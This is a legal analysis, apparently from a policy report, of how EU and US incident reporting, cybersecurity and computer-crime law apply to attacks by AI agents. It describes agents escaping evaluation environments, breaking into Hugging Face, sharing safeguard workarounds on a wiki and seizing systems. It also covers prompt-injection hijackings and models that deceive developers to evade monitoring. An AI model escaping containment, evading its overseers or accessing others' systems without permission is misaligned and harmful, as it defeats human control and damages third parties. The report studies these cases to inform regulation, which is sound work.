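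Even without a safe harbour, courts and regulators can use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell thinks NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which adapts the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, could become "a de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The October guidance could play the same role for laboratories, since it will be difficult for a laboratory to argue in 2027 that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

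Such evidence is not conclusive. A company that departs from a standard can win if it had a good reason. A company can also lose despite following every common practice, because American courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, that an entire industry may be less careful than the law demands.

### A hijacked booking agent

Suppose a travel agency in Ohio applies every subcategory of NIST's framework to its booking agent. It lists the agent in its inventory, identifies hidden instructions as a risk, and gives a named employee the means to switch the agent off. It also decides to check the agent's records only on Mondays, and documents why that is enough. One Tuesday night, in less than a minute, the agent opens a hotel's web page, reads an invisible instruction and sends 4,000 customers' passport details to a stranger. The employee notices at the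 Monday check six days later and switches the agent off.

The agency could plausibly claim that it followed the framework throughout. It monitored the agent in production, as Measure 2.4 recommends, and it had the mechanism described in Manage 2.4. A critic could object that the agent did not "fail safely" and that a weekly check is not real-time monitoring. But the agency chose its own risk tolerance, as NIST allows, and no auditor or regulator is responsible for judging that choice.

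A faster employee would not have protected the data, but a fixed rule outside the model might have. Such a rule could have let the agent read hotel websites but send customers' details only to approved addresses. The October guidance, OWASP and Singapore all recommend limits of this sort. The agency could have adopted the same rule under NIST's framework by deciding to mitigate the risk of hidden instructions, but the framework did not require it to.

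Following NIST's AI framework does not give the agency a defence under Ohio's safe harbour, but a cybersecurity programme that conformed to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework might, at least against claims that poor security led to the breach. The agency has probably kept any promise it made to a corporate client to follow the AI framework, but has probably broken any promise it made to keep travellers' data confidential.

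Customers who sue for negligence must show that the agency was careless. The agency will produce its risk assessment and monitoring plan to show that it took care. The customers can use the same documents to show that the agency knew about hidden instructions and still left the agent unwatched for six days.

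## Which incidents must be reported, and how soon

NIST recommends telling affected communities about AI incidents, but this is voluntary. The EU AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies that make AI systems or models to report such incidents. Attacked organisations and makers of vulnerable software have separate duties under cybersecurity law.

The AI Act imposes reporting duties on providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) and makers of systemic-risk models (Article 55). Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice supplies the details for the model makers. The three state laws share one definition of a reportable incident and differ mainly in their deadlines.

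| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | No duty to publish | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
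| AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 | Makers of systemic-risk models | Serious incident, which under the Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code | AI Office | No duty to publish | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for older ones |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
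| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour report as in California | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | State emergency agency and Attorney General; 24-hour report as in California | Anonymised yearly summary by January 2029 | 1 January 2027 |

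### Serious incidents in EU law

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes. These are death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of a customer database fits best under the third, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right.

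The European Union's *Article 73* requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15 days are an outer limit. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and the authority has seven days from the notification to take its own measures. Until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This restriction applies only to investigations, so it should not prevent an emergency shutdown of an agent during an attack, but a cautious lawyer might still want to save the agent's memory and logs first.

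It is unclear when providers must start reporting. Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the main rules for those, so providers will probably have nothing to report until the postponed rules apply. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the duty as already applicable to AI in certain regulated products, though none of the four cases involves such a product.

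The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission issued a draft almost eight weeks late and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. Final guidance would help providers. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised this.

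Incident reports for systemic-risk models go to the Commission, according to *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025). act legal lists the same deadlines as Commitment 9: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

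The five-day category matters most for agents because it expressly includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, neither of which appears in the Act's definition. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that it has to report a break-in only if the break-in leads to one of the four harms in the Act.

### Critical safety incidents, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the definition almost word for word.

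The clause on model weights covers unauthorised access, changes and theft, but only if death or bodily injury results. Stealing a leading model's weights is therefore not a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider version of the clause that also counts property damage, but that version does not apply to the duty to report.

The catastrophe clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means that harm on the scale described earlier (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) must actually have happened. A state attorney general could argue that a risk of that size has materialised even if the damage happened to be small, but that would be a strained reading. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

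The loss-of-control clause covers any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. This threshold is much lower than is often reported. Newsroom America, for example, omits it and lists only more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or certain kinds of deception. If an agent escaped from a laboratory and disabled a hospital's equipment, and one patient was hurt, the developer would have to report it. However, none of the three laws defines "loss of control".

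The deception clause is the only one that requires no actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. Only this clause has an exception for evaluations. A developer need not report deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it, but if someone is injured during a test, the loss-of-control clause still applies.

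The developer initially decides whether an event meets the definition. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, while the deadlines in New York and Illinois run from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, which makes it harder to wait for a long internal investigation to end. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's shorter deadline as one of its marked departures from California's law. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but in all three states the attorney general can seek penalties for a missing report only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

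Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but the state offices do not have to review the public's reports. All three laws exempt developers' incident reports from public-records requests. The offices may share developers' reports with other parts of government, but they have no duty to warn a company that might be the next target.

### Espionage, hijacking and the open-weight model

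Of these rules, the Code most clearly covers the espionage campaign, because it was a cyberattack in which Anthropic's model did most of the work. A signatory would have had five days after learning of the model's involvement to file a first report, a deadline that would have fallen about halfway through Anthropic's ten-day investigation. Whether Article 55 already applied in September 2025 depends on when Anthropic released the model. California's law was not yet in force and would probably not have required a report anyway, because nobody has reported injuries or damage on the scale of a billion dollars, and Claude did not deceive Anthropic, although the spies deceived Claude.

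In the Antigravity case, hidden text deceives the agent, so the deception clause does not apply either. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and a programming agent is usually not one. If Google's own model was running the agent, Google might have to report under the Code, but it could reasonably doubt that the theft of one programmer's credentials is a "serious" breach. Thefts from thousands of programmers through the same web page might qualify. Google would also have to learn of the theft, and the programmer and the employer might not notice anything for months.

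If the publisher in the open-weight case has signed the Code and its model poses systemic risk, it has five days to report the attack after learning that its model was involved, but it may never learn this. The state laws would not apply, because copying patient files does not physically injure anyone. If the agent had also disabled a ventilator, lawyers would have to argue about whether anyone "lost control" of the model, because its publisher had given it away and a criminal was directing it throughout.

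### Did OpenAI have to disclose its agents' attacks?

MIT Technology Review's "Who's liable when AI agents go rogue?", as summarised by Newsroom America, concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incidents at Hugging Face, the German wiki and RubyGems. This is probably right under American AI law, though the legal definition makes the answer less certain than it appears from the press summary.

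Only California's law was in force. No death, injury or billion-dollar loss is known, so only the deception clause could require a report. That clause exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI might point to this exception, since the Hugging Face attack began in what TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* calls "a supposedly sealed evaluation environment". Read literally, though, the exception does not apply, because ExploitGym tested hacking skill.

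OpenAI has a stronger argument that the agents' conduct was not "deceptive". An agent that exploits a flaw to reach the internet defeats a control, but it does not necessarily mislead anyone. The published accounts mostly describe agents getting around OpenAI's controls. This defence would be much weaker if the agents' written reasoning showed that they had disguised their activity from OpenAI's monitors. The last condition is also open to argument. The break-in is some evidence of an increased risk of catastrophic cyberattacks, but the agents' theft fell far short of $1 billion in damage.

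OpenAI may find the wiki harder to explain, because the agents used it to share ways around OpenAI's safeguards. That is closer to subverting the developer's controls than stealing test answers is. If those agents were in training and not under evaluation, the exception would not apply. But the 15-day reporting period starts only when the incident is discovered, and it is not publicly known when OpenAI first connected the wiki edits with its own agents.

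OpenAI holds much of the evidence that would settle these points, and it also had to decide whether to report. Newsroom America reports that California, Alabama, Montana and a coalition of 15 other states have demanded information from the company under consumer protection law. Their reliance on law meant for dishonest sellers suggests that the AI laws gave them little power to demand it.

For Hugging Face, the answer is probably different under EU law, as Herbosch also argues. OpenAI signed the Code, and an agent's break-in at another company is a cyberattack on any ordinary reading. OpenAI learned on 20 July that it was probably looking at the same incident as Hugging Face, so its first report would have been due around 25 July. The main objection, discussed earlier, is that the Act may not cover models still being tested. Another is that the Code is voluntary and its five-day category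 goes beyond the Act. To find a breach of Article 55 itself, the AI Office would have to show one of the four statutory harms, most plausibly through any personal data the agents obtained.

The same reasoning applies to RubyGems if Kitts and colleagues are right that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because those agents tried to steal users' access keys. It applies less easily to the wiki, which anyone could edit.

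Even if the rules had clearly required a report, OpenAI would have had to send it only to the AI Office or California's emergency office, not to Hugging Face, the volunteers who ran the wiki, or the public.

### Several companies, one incident

Before anyone can report an incident, someone has to connect the harm to a particular system, which is difficult when several companies' components interact. Suppose the recruitment agent from the earlier example runs on one company's model, uses a second company's plug-in to reach a job board, and exchanges messages there with the job board's own agent. The recruitment agent then sends the applicants' files to the wrong recipient. The model maker sees ordinary text, the plug-in company sees a valid request, and the employer sees that a file went to an unexpected recipient. Each could honestly believe that one of the others is at fault.

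Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the Code acknowledges risks that arise only from interactions between agents, where no single output is harmful. The Code does not explain what model makers should do about these risks, or whether they are responsible for them. Gardhouse and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "many hands" problem, and argue that providers' disclosure duties do not adequately address it.

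The legal standard is lower than this criticism might suggest. Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, and a provider may file an incomplete report. New York's law lets a developer assert that someone else may be responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as a way for companies to qualify their liability when they report. This option may well encourage reporting, because a company can describe an incident without accepting blame.

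A harder problem arises when no single company has enough information to form even a reasonable suspicion. In July, Hugging Face had evidence of an intrusion and OpenAI had the records of its agents, but for nine days neither company connected the two. A lower reporting threshold would not have helped much while neither knew what the other had. It might have helped if both had reported suspicious events to the same office, but the AI laws do not require anything of the victim, and cybersecurity reports often go to a different authority.

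### Deadlines in days, attacks in hours

An agent can take a great many actions before a report is due. At one action per second, it would take about 1.3 million in 15 days, 259,000 in New York's 72 hours, and 86,400 in 24 hours. Real attacks may be slower. Dubach gives an average rate of one action every 20 to 25 seconds for the Hugging Face attack. At that rate, an agent would take roughly 52,000 to 65,000 actions in 15 days, three or four times as many as the whole attack involved.

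The delay can also be longer than the deadline, because the deadline is counted from when a company becomes aware of an incident, which may be weeks after the agent has finished. Under Article 73, the authority then has up to seven more days to act.

Defenders of these laws can reply that reports are meant to help regulators see patterns, correct unsafe products and revise the rules, not to stop an attack in progress. They can add that a hurried report may be wrong about the cause. This is mostly right, and shortening the deadlines to an hour would probably produce many alarming reports with very little information.

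But reporting also has more urgent aims than learning. The California Legislature wants authorities to be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks", and the Commission lists quick action among the aims of Article 73. Fast reports can serve those aims when an attack lasts for days or when the same agents move on to new targets, as OpenAI's agents did. If learning is the main purpose, however, the narrow definitions of reportable incidents are a bigger defect than the slow deadlines.

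### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused grave harm but did not meet the legal threshold for reporting. OpenAI had several before the attack on Hugging Face, including the agents' escape to the internet by 26 May and their seizure of the software store, which OpenAI discovered on 4 July. On the facts known so far, neither event clearly led to any of the harms in the AI Act's definition. Only the deception clause of California's law could have applied to them.

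If a law had required OpenAI to report the events of 26 May within 15 days, the report would have arrived by 10 June, a month before agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. A rule that covered more kinds of incident but allowed more time to report them would have given regulators far more useful warning than a narrower rule with a faster deadline. It is less certain that regulators would have acted on the warning, since OpenAI's own staff knew about the events and let the work continue. But an outside office might have noticed the attack on RubyGems two weeks earlier and asked OpenAI whether there was a connection.

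According to Newsroom America, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told MIT Technology Review that only the worst and most immediately harmful events will qualify for reporting under the state laws. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required broader reporting.

Some information about near misses may reach regulators by other routes. Under the Code, signatories should include connected near misses when they report a serious incident, though by then the harm has happened. Large developers also send California's emergency office periodic summaries of risk from internal use, which could mention an escape if the developer considers it relevant to catastrophic risk. New York's new office may consider further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. It might be able to require reports of near misses this way, but developers would probably object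 that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition. Legislators have also proposed bills that would widen reporting.

The usual argument against a wider duty is that regulators would receive too many reports. Agents are routinely denied access to systems. If every failed login or refused connection counted as a near miss, companies would file thousands of reports to protect themselves, and the important ones would be hard to find. This concern is serious because Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments already struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to supervise agents.

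The number of reports depends on the threshold for reporting. One option is to require a report whenever an agent enters, or tries to enter, an outsider's system without permission. Public accounts from 2026 describe perhaps a dozen such cases involving the leading laboratories, including three or four at Anthropic, depending on the account. There are surely undisclosed cases too, but an office with a small technical staff could read several times that number of reports. This rule would not have covered the seizure of OpenAI's software store, because the store was OpenAI's own system. A useful rule would therefore also need to cover agents that escape from their test environment or take control of the systems meant to contain them.

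Routine failures could go into a periodic summary instead of individual reports. The Code already lets companies group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one, so OpenAI could have reported 15,000 wiki edits as a single event. The volume of reports would be much harder to manage if the duty extended to every business that uses an agent, since hijacking attempts against ordinary office software may soon be as common as spam.

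## What cybersecurity law requires of victims and software makers

Outside emergencies, cybersecurity law sets shorter reporting deadlines than AI law. A hospital has 24 hours to send a first warning about a serious break-in, and a bank may have only four. But these duties fall mostly on the organisation under attack or the maker of the vulnerable software, so the company whose agent did the damage may not have to report anything.

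| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadlines | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, and some smaller ones | Incident with a significant impact on their services | Early warning 24 hours after awareness; notification after 72 hours; final report one month after the notification | October 2024, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Actively exploited flaw, or severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a remedy is available (flaws) or one month after the notification (incidents) | 11 September 2026 |
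| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | Major computer-related incident | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness; update 72 hours later; final report a month after that | 17 January 2025 |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical-infrastructure organisations that the final rule defines | Substantial cyber incident, or payment of a ransom | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours after a payment | The date set by the final rule |

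### NIS2 and the organisation under attack

The European Union's NIS2 directive (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million. It covers some organisations, such as providers of public telecoms networks, whatever their size. The directive takes effect through national laws, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that details may vary between countries.

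Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, including access control, backups, supplier security and incident handling. The directive's definition of incident handling includes detecting and containing incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) adds detail for cloud providers, online marketplaces and some other digital services. According to its recitals, these companies should monitor their networks and use signs of unusual traffic to detect attacks "in a timely manner".

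NIS2 therefore requires the victim to watch for an attack while it is running and to contain it. But the victim controls only its own network, so an agent it removes can then try another target.

Under Article 23, the victim must report an incident that has caused or could cause it severe disruption or financial loss, or could cause considerable damage to others. According to *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, a reprint of the directive's recitals, the early warning should include only the information needed to alert the authority and let the victim ask for help, and reporting should not divert staff from the response. The national response team should reply within 24 hours of receiving the warning where possible, with advice if the victim asks for it.

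A victim may therefore wait two days for official advice. The time limit also starts late, because a company counts as "aware" only when an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. The agents at Hugging Face needed less than thirteen hours to gain administrator access.

NIS2 does more than the AI laws to warn other potential victims. Authorities can alert other EU countries and the public, and organisations must tell customers how to protect themselves from a significant threat that may affect them. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that American governments should have a similar power to pass information from AI incident reports to vulnerable companies.

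### The Cyber Resilience Act and the software maker

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, binds manufacturers of "products with digital elements". These are hardware and software products on the EU market, including any remote processing the product needs to function and for which the manufacturer is responsible. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design new products securely, release them without known exploitable flaws and supply security updates.

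The reporting duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers products already on the market. Manufacturers send reports through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA. In July, ENISA (2026) was still recommending use of the platform "once it is functional".

Attackers can exploit a flaw widely before the first report is due. In October 2026, AI agents found unknown flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the public announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions soon afterwards, according to figures from the company's head that Casovan relays in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. A 24-hour report can still help if the manufacturer learns of the attacks before the public does.

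The Act's design rules mainly protect a product's users, but one also protects outsiders. Manufacturers must minimise a product's negative impact on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. This rule could cover an agent that floods a stranger's server with requests, but probably not one that copies the server's database, because the service stays available.

#### When an agent is a product

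Whether the Act covers an agent depends largely on how the customer receives it. A programming environment that the user installs, such as Google's Antigravity, is a software product. The hosted model behind it can count as part of the product if Google is responsible for the model's processing. An agent that customers use only through a website is generally a service, which the Act does not cover. The Act also does not cover a laboratory's internal prototype, because it never reaches the market.

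It is less clear whether the Act covers open-weight models, because it defines software as computer code and a model's weights are numbers. The Act also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that sells a complete agent that includes the weights would find it much harder to argue that it has no product. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act can also apply indirectly, when a coding agent's output goes into somebody else's product.

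If Antigravity is covered, its susceptibility to hidden instructions looks like a "vulnerability", which the Act defines as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. If a criminal had used PromptArmor's trick after 11 September 2026, Google would have had 24 hours from learning of it to send an early warning. It is less clear what Google would have to do when the next malicious page appeared, because that page might exploit a new flaw or the one Google had already reported and could not fully repair.

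### Financial firms and American infrastructure

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, replaces NIS2's security and reporting rules for the financial firms it covers. Its four-hour deadline for reporting a major incident starts only once the firm has classified the incident as major, based on factors such as the number of clients affected and the data lost. A bank has to report even if a supplier's AI agent was at fault. The supplier's own obligations come mainly from its contract with the bank, unless EU supervisors have designated it as critical to the financial sector.

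In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 leaves CISA to define most of its scope by rule. The agency's April 2024 proposal would cover organisations larger than small businesses in sixteen critical sectors, and some smaller ones. Congress set a deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, but CISA missed it and moved its target to May 2026. Organisations do not have to meet the law's reporting deadlines until a final rule takes effect.

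CIRCIA's definition of an incident fits attacks by AI agents fairly well. It covers any event that jeopardises a computer system or its data "without lawful authority", so a victim would not need to know whether anyone intended the attack.

### AI companies as covered organisations

NIS2 lists cloud computing services but does not list AI laboratories by name. It defines a cloud computing service as one that lets customers administer a scalable pool of shared computing resources on demand and access it remotely. A company that rents out servers clearly fits. The recitals also count software used over the internet as cloud computing, so a company that sells access to a hosted model may well be covered. The company could object that a customer who sends questions to a model is not administering computing resources.

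A laboratory might also be a "research organisation", another type of entity that NIS2 lists, if its primary goal is applied research for commercial use. A laboratory with millions of paying subscribers could argue that its primary goal is selling a service. Either way, NIS2 deals mainly with the security of the laboratory's own systems and services, and much less with what its agents do to other people's.

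### Hugging Face from both ends

#### What the victim might owe

Hugging Face resembles a cloud provider because it lets customers run AI applications on its machines, and it is probably large enough for NIS2 to cover. Under the Commission's regulation, the actual or possible theft of a cloud provider's trade secrets is enough to make an incident significant. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, and this rule does not depend on who took them or why.

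Another criterion is that a "suspectedly malicious action" compromised data related to the service. Hugging Face had good reason to suspect malice when it found an unknown intruder. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that the company's chief executive later saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, but by then an early warning would have been due. A victim that knew from the start that a test had gone wrong might have more trouble applying this criterion. The incident could still meet another one, such as a loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

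If Hugging Face became reasonably certain of a significant incident on 14 July, for example, it would have had to send an early warning by 15 July, a notification by 17 July and a final report about a month later. It would probably have sent these to the French authorities, because it has a large office in France. France missed the October 2024 deadline for turning NIS2 into national law, so whether anyone could have enforced these dates depends on the French rules in force that July.

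The notice that Hugging Face published on 16 July 2026 mentions law enforcement but no cybersecurity or data protection authority. The company may still have informed one. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company said it had told data protection authorities after a breach in 2024. The 2026 notice also told users to replace their access tokens, which is the kind of practical advice that NIS2 requires.

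#### What the source might owe

If OpenAI counts as a cloud provider, the agents' seizure of its software store was arguably an incident on its own network. But the Commission's criteria, which are exhaustive according to the recitals, mostly concern the provider's own losses, secrets and services. They cover damage to an unrelated party's servers only if the incident could kill someone or seriously harm their health.

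The directive's general test is broader because it also covers considerable damage to other people or companies. It applies to types of organisation for which the Commission has not written special criteria, including research organisations. OpenAI might therefore have to report more as a research organisation than as a cloud provider.

The best argument for binding the source of an attack comes from Article 21, which also requires organisations to take measures to prevent or minimise the impact of incidents "on other services". A regulator could argue that once agents had taken over part of a laboratory's network, the laboratory had to stop the incident from spreading to Hugging Face. This reading fits the wording, although legislators were probably thinking of failures that spread between connected services, such as a power cut that disables a hospital.

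The Cyber Resilience Act would have added little, even if its reporting duty had applied in July. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. OpenAI told the vendor about the flaw, but the Act does not require software users to report flaws to vendors.

The vendor might not have had to report the flaw either. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission, and its recitals exclude flaws found through good-faith testing. An agent that escapes from a test fits neither description well. A flaw that an agent had just used to break into another company could therefore stay out of the official reporting system because nobody had meant any harm.

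Only AI law could clearly require OpenAI to report the attack itself. The company has since filed a report under the AI Act about the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### The hospital and the spies' targets

The hospital in the open-weight case is much easier to classify, because NIS2 covers healthcare providers. If staff discover the theft at seven in the morning and quickly confirm it, the early warning is due by about seven the next day. EU data protection law separately requires the hospital to report the theft of patients' data within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Both deadlines apply even though nobody can identify the model or the criminal.

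In the espionage case, any European chemical manufacturer or government agency that Claude broke into might have had to report under NIS2, and any bank under DORA. Anthropic probably would not have had to report, because the campaign left Anthropic's services intact.

### Rules written for human attackers

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that agents strain this whole body of law because cybersecurity developed around human adversaries, who take hours or days to break in, move step by step from scouting to theft, and leave traces of their habits that help investigators identify them. An agent can work faster, one operator can run thousands at once, and attackers can manipulate the agents that a company itself uses. They see the EU's problem as one of "regulatory fit", not a shortage of rules. They make the same criticism of the Cybersecurity Package that the Commission proposed in January 2026,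 which concentrates on insecure components, foreign suppliers and attacks from outside.

Csernatoni and Pawlak are mainly concerned about agents that already have permission to be inside the network. Conventional security tools look for separate suspicious events, such as an unknown program or a failed login. A hijacked AI office assistant may not trigger these tools, because each of its steps is permitted. It may also store a harmful instruction and act on it over many sessions. They conclude that EU rules rely too much on model developers and require too little of the organisations that give agents this access.

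Defenders' duties arguably apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. NIS2 takes an "all-hazards approach", and the Commission's regulation lists system failures, human error and natural phenomena alongside malicious acts, so a company cannot excuse itself because the intruder was software. ENISA writes that "security fundamentals will not change" and wants authorities to use NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act as they stand. Casovan similarly recommends prompt updates, a list of the software in use and strong account protection.

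The reply is convincing about whether the rules apply. It even covers one of Csernatoni and Pawlak's own examples, a bug that let Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarise confidential emails for weeks. Under NIS2, any event that compromises the confidentiality of data is an incident, even if there is no attacker. The reply is weaker on the Cyber Resilience Act, where the "malicious actor" test depends on intent, and the reply does not address the source of an attack.

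ENISA largely agrees with the critics about speed. It cites industry research in which attackers took a median of 72 minutes from first access to removing data. It also describes an "authority gap", in which committees that approve changes to computer systems cannot meet quickly enough to authorise a defence. ENISA wants security teams to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes, and it warns that national authorities may receive more reports at once than they can handle.

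NIS2 does not set a response time in minutes, but it may come to require faster defences without an amendment. Under Article 21, whether security measures are appropriate depends on the state of the art, cost and risk. As automated detection becomes normal, a large company that leaves weekend alerts unread until Monday will find it harder to call its measures appropriate. A small hospital could more easily argue that faster defences cost too much, although Csernatoni and Pawlak expect hospitals to be among the most vulnerable targets.

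## Who is legally responsible when no human intended the attack

A person who tells an AI agent to break into a computer is as guilty as someone who types every command by hand. That includes the criminal in the open-weight case and the operators in the espionage case. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime, among other things, to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish much the same conduct. According to Cohen and colleagues, a June 2026 executive order also directs the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully.

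An uninstructed attack leaves prosecutors without such a defendant, even if they know exactly whose agent it was.

### Why hacking law fits badly

The argument that nobody commits this crime in an uninstructed attack has four premises:

1. The CFAA punishes unauthorised access only if it is knowing or intentional.
2. An AI agent is not a person in law, so nothing it writes about its plans counts as criminal intent.
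3. No employee chose the target or knew at the time that the agent was inside it.
4. A company can form a criminal intent only through the people who work for it.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, broadly accepts the conclusion. He told Johnson (2026) in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Department policy supports him, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. The department could change its policy, but the statute would still require intent.

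Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company whose agent launched such an attack could plead ignorance. After a second, third or fourth incident, he says, the next one is at least "knowing". His argument gained support in November 2026, when the California Attorney General sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

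Someone can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is inside a particular company's servers. Similarly, a haulage firm with 80 past accidents knows that its lorries will probably crash again, but it does not intend the next crash. Such a record is better evidence of recklessness than of intent. Recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk.

Prosecutors could also try to combine what different employees knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let a jury treat a company's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. At OpenAI, different staff knew about the May escape and the June alert. But by OpenAI's account, nobody there had yet connected its agents with Hugging Face, so the employees' combined knowledge would still not include that connection, which is the most important fact.

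Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, they "would read like a criminal indictment". Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* similarly finds every element of the offence in OpenAI's announcement.

Ohm's substitution of an employee for the agents works well for the conduct, since the agents plainly used stolen credentials and took data. But it also adds the disputed element, criminal intent, because an employee can have it. American courts can then attribute the employee's crime to the company if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Ohm's point is stronger as a criticism of the law than as a description of it, because a company that gives an employee's work to an agent may escape criminal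 liability for the same acts.

#### The recklessness provision

Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic that a prosecution could succeed. They point to a CFAA provision that applies when someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. They suggest a company might be reckless if it disables a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it a way to reach the internet.

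In this provision, however, recklessness relates only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, so the provision most clearly fits a hacker who breaks in on purpose and crashes the system by accident. The provision also requires "damage", which the CFAA defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying files may not qualify.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 case in which a carmaker's remote update unintentionally damaged a vehicle's system. The court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche and Morris deliberately sent out the update and the program, whereas no employee sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

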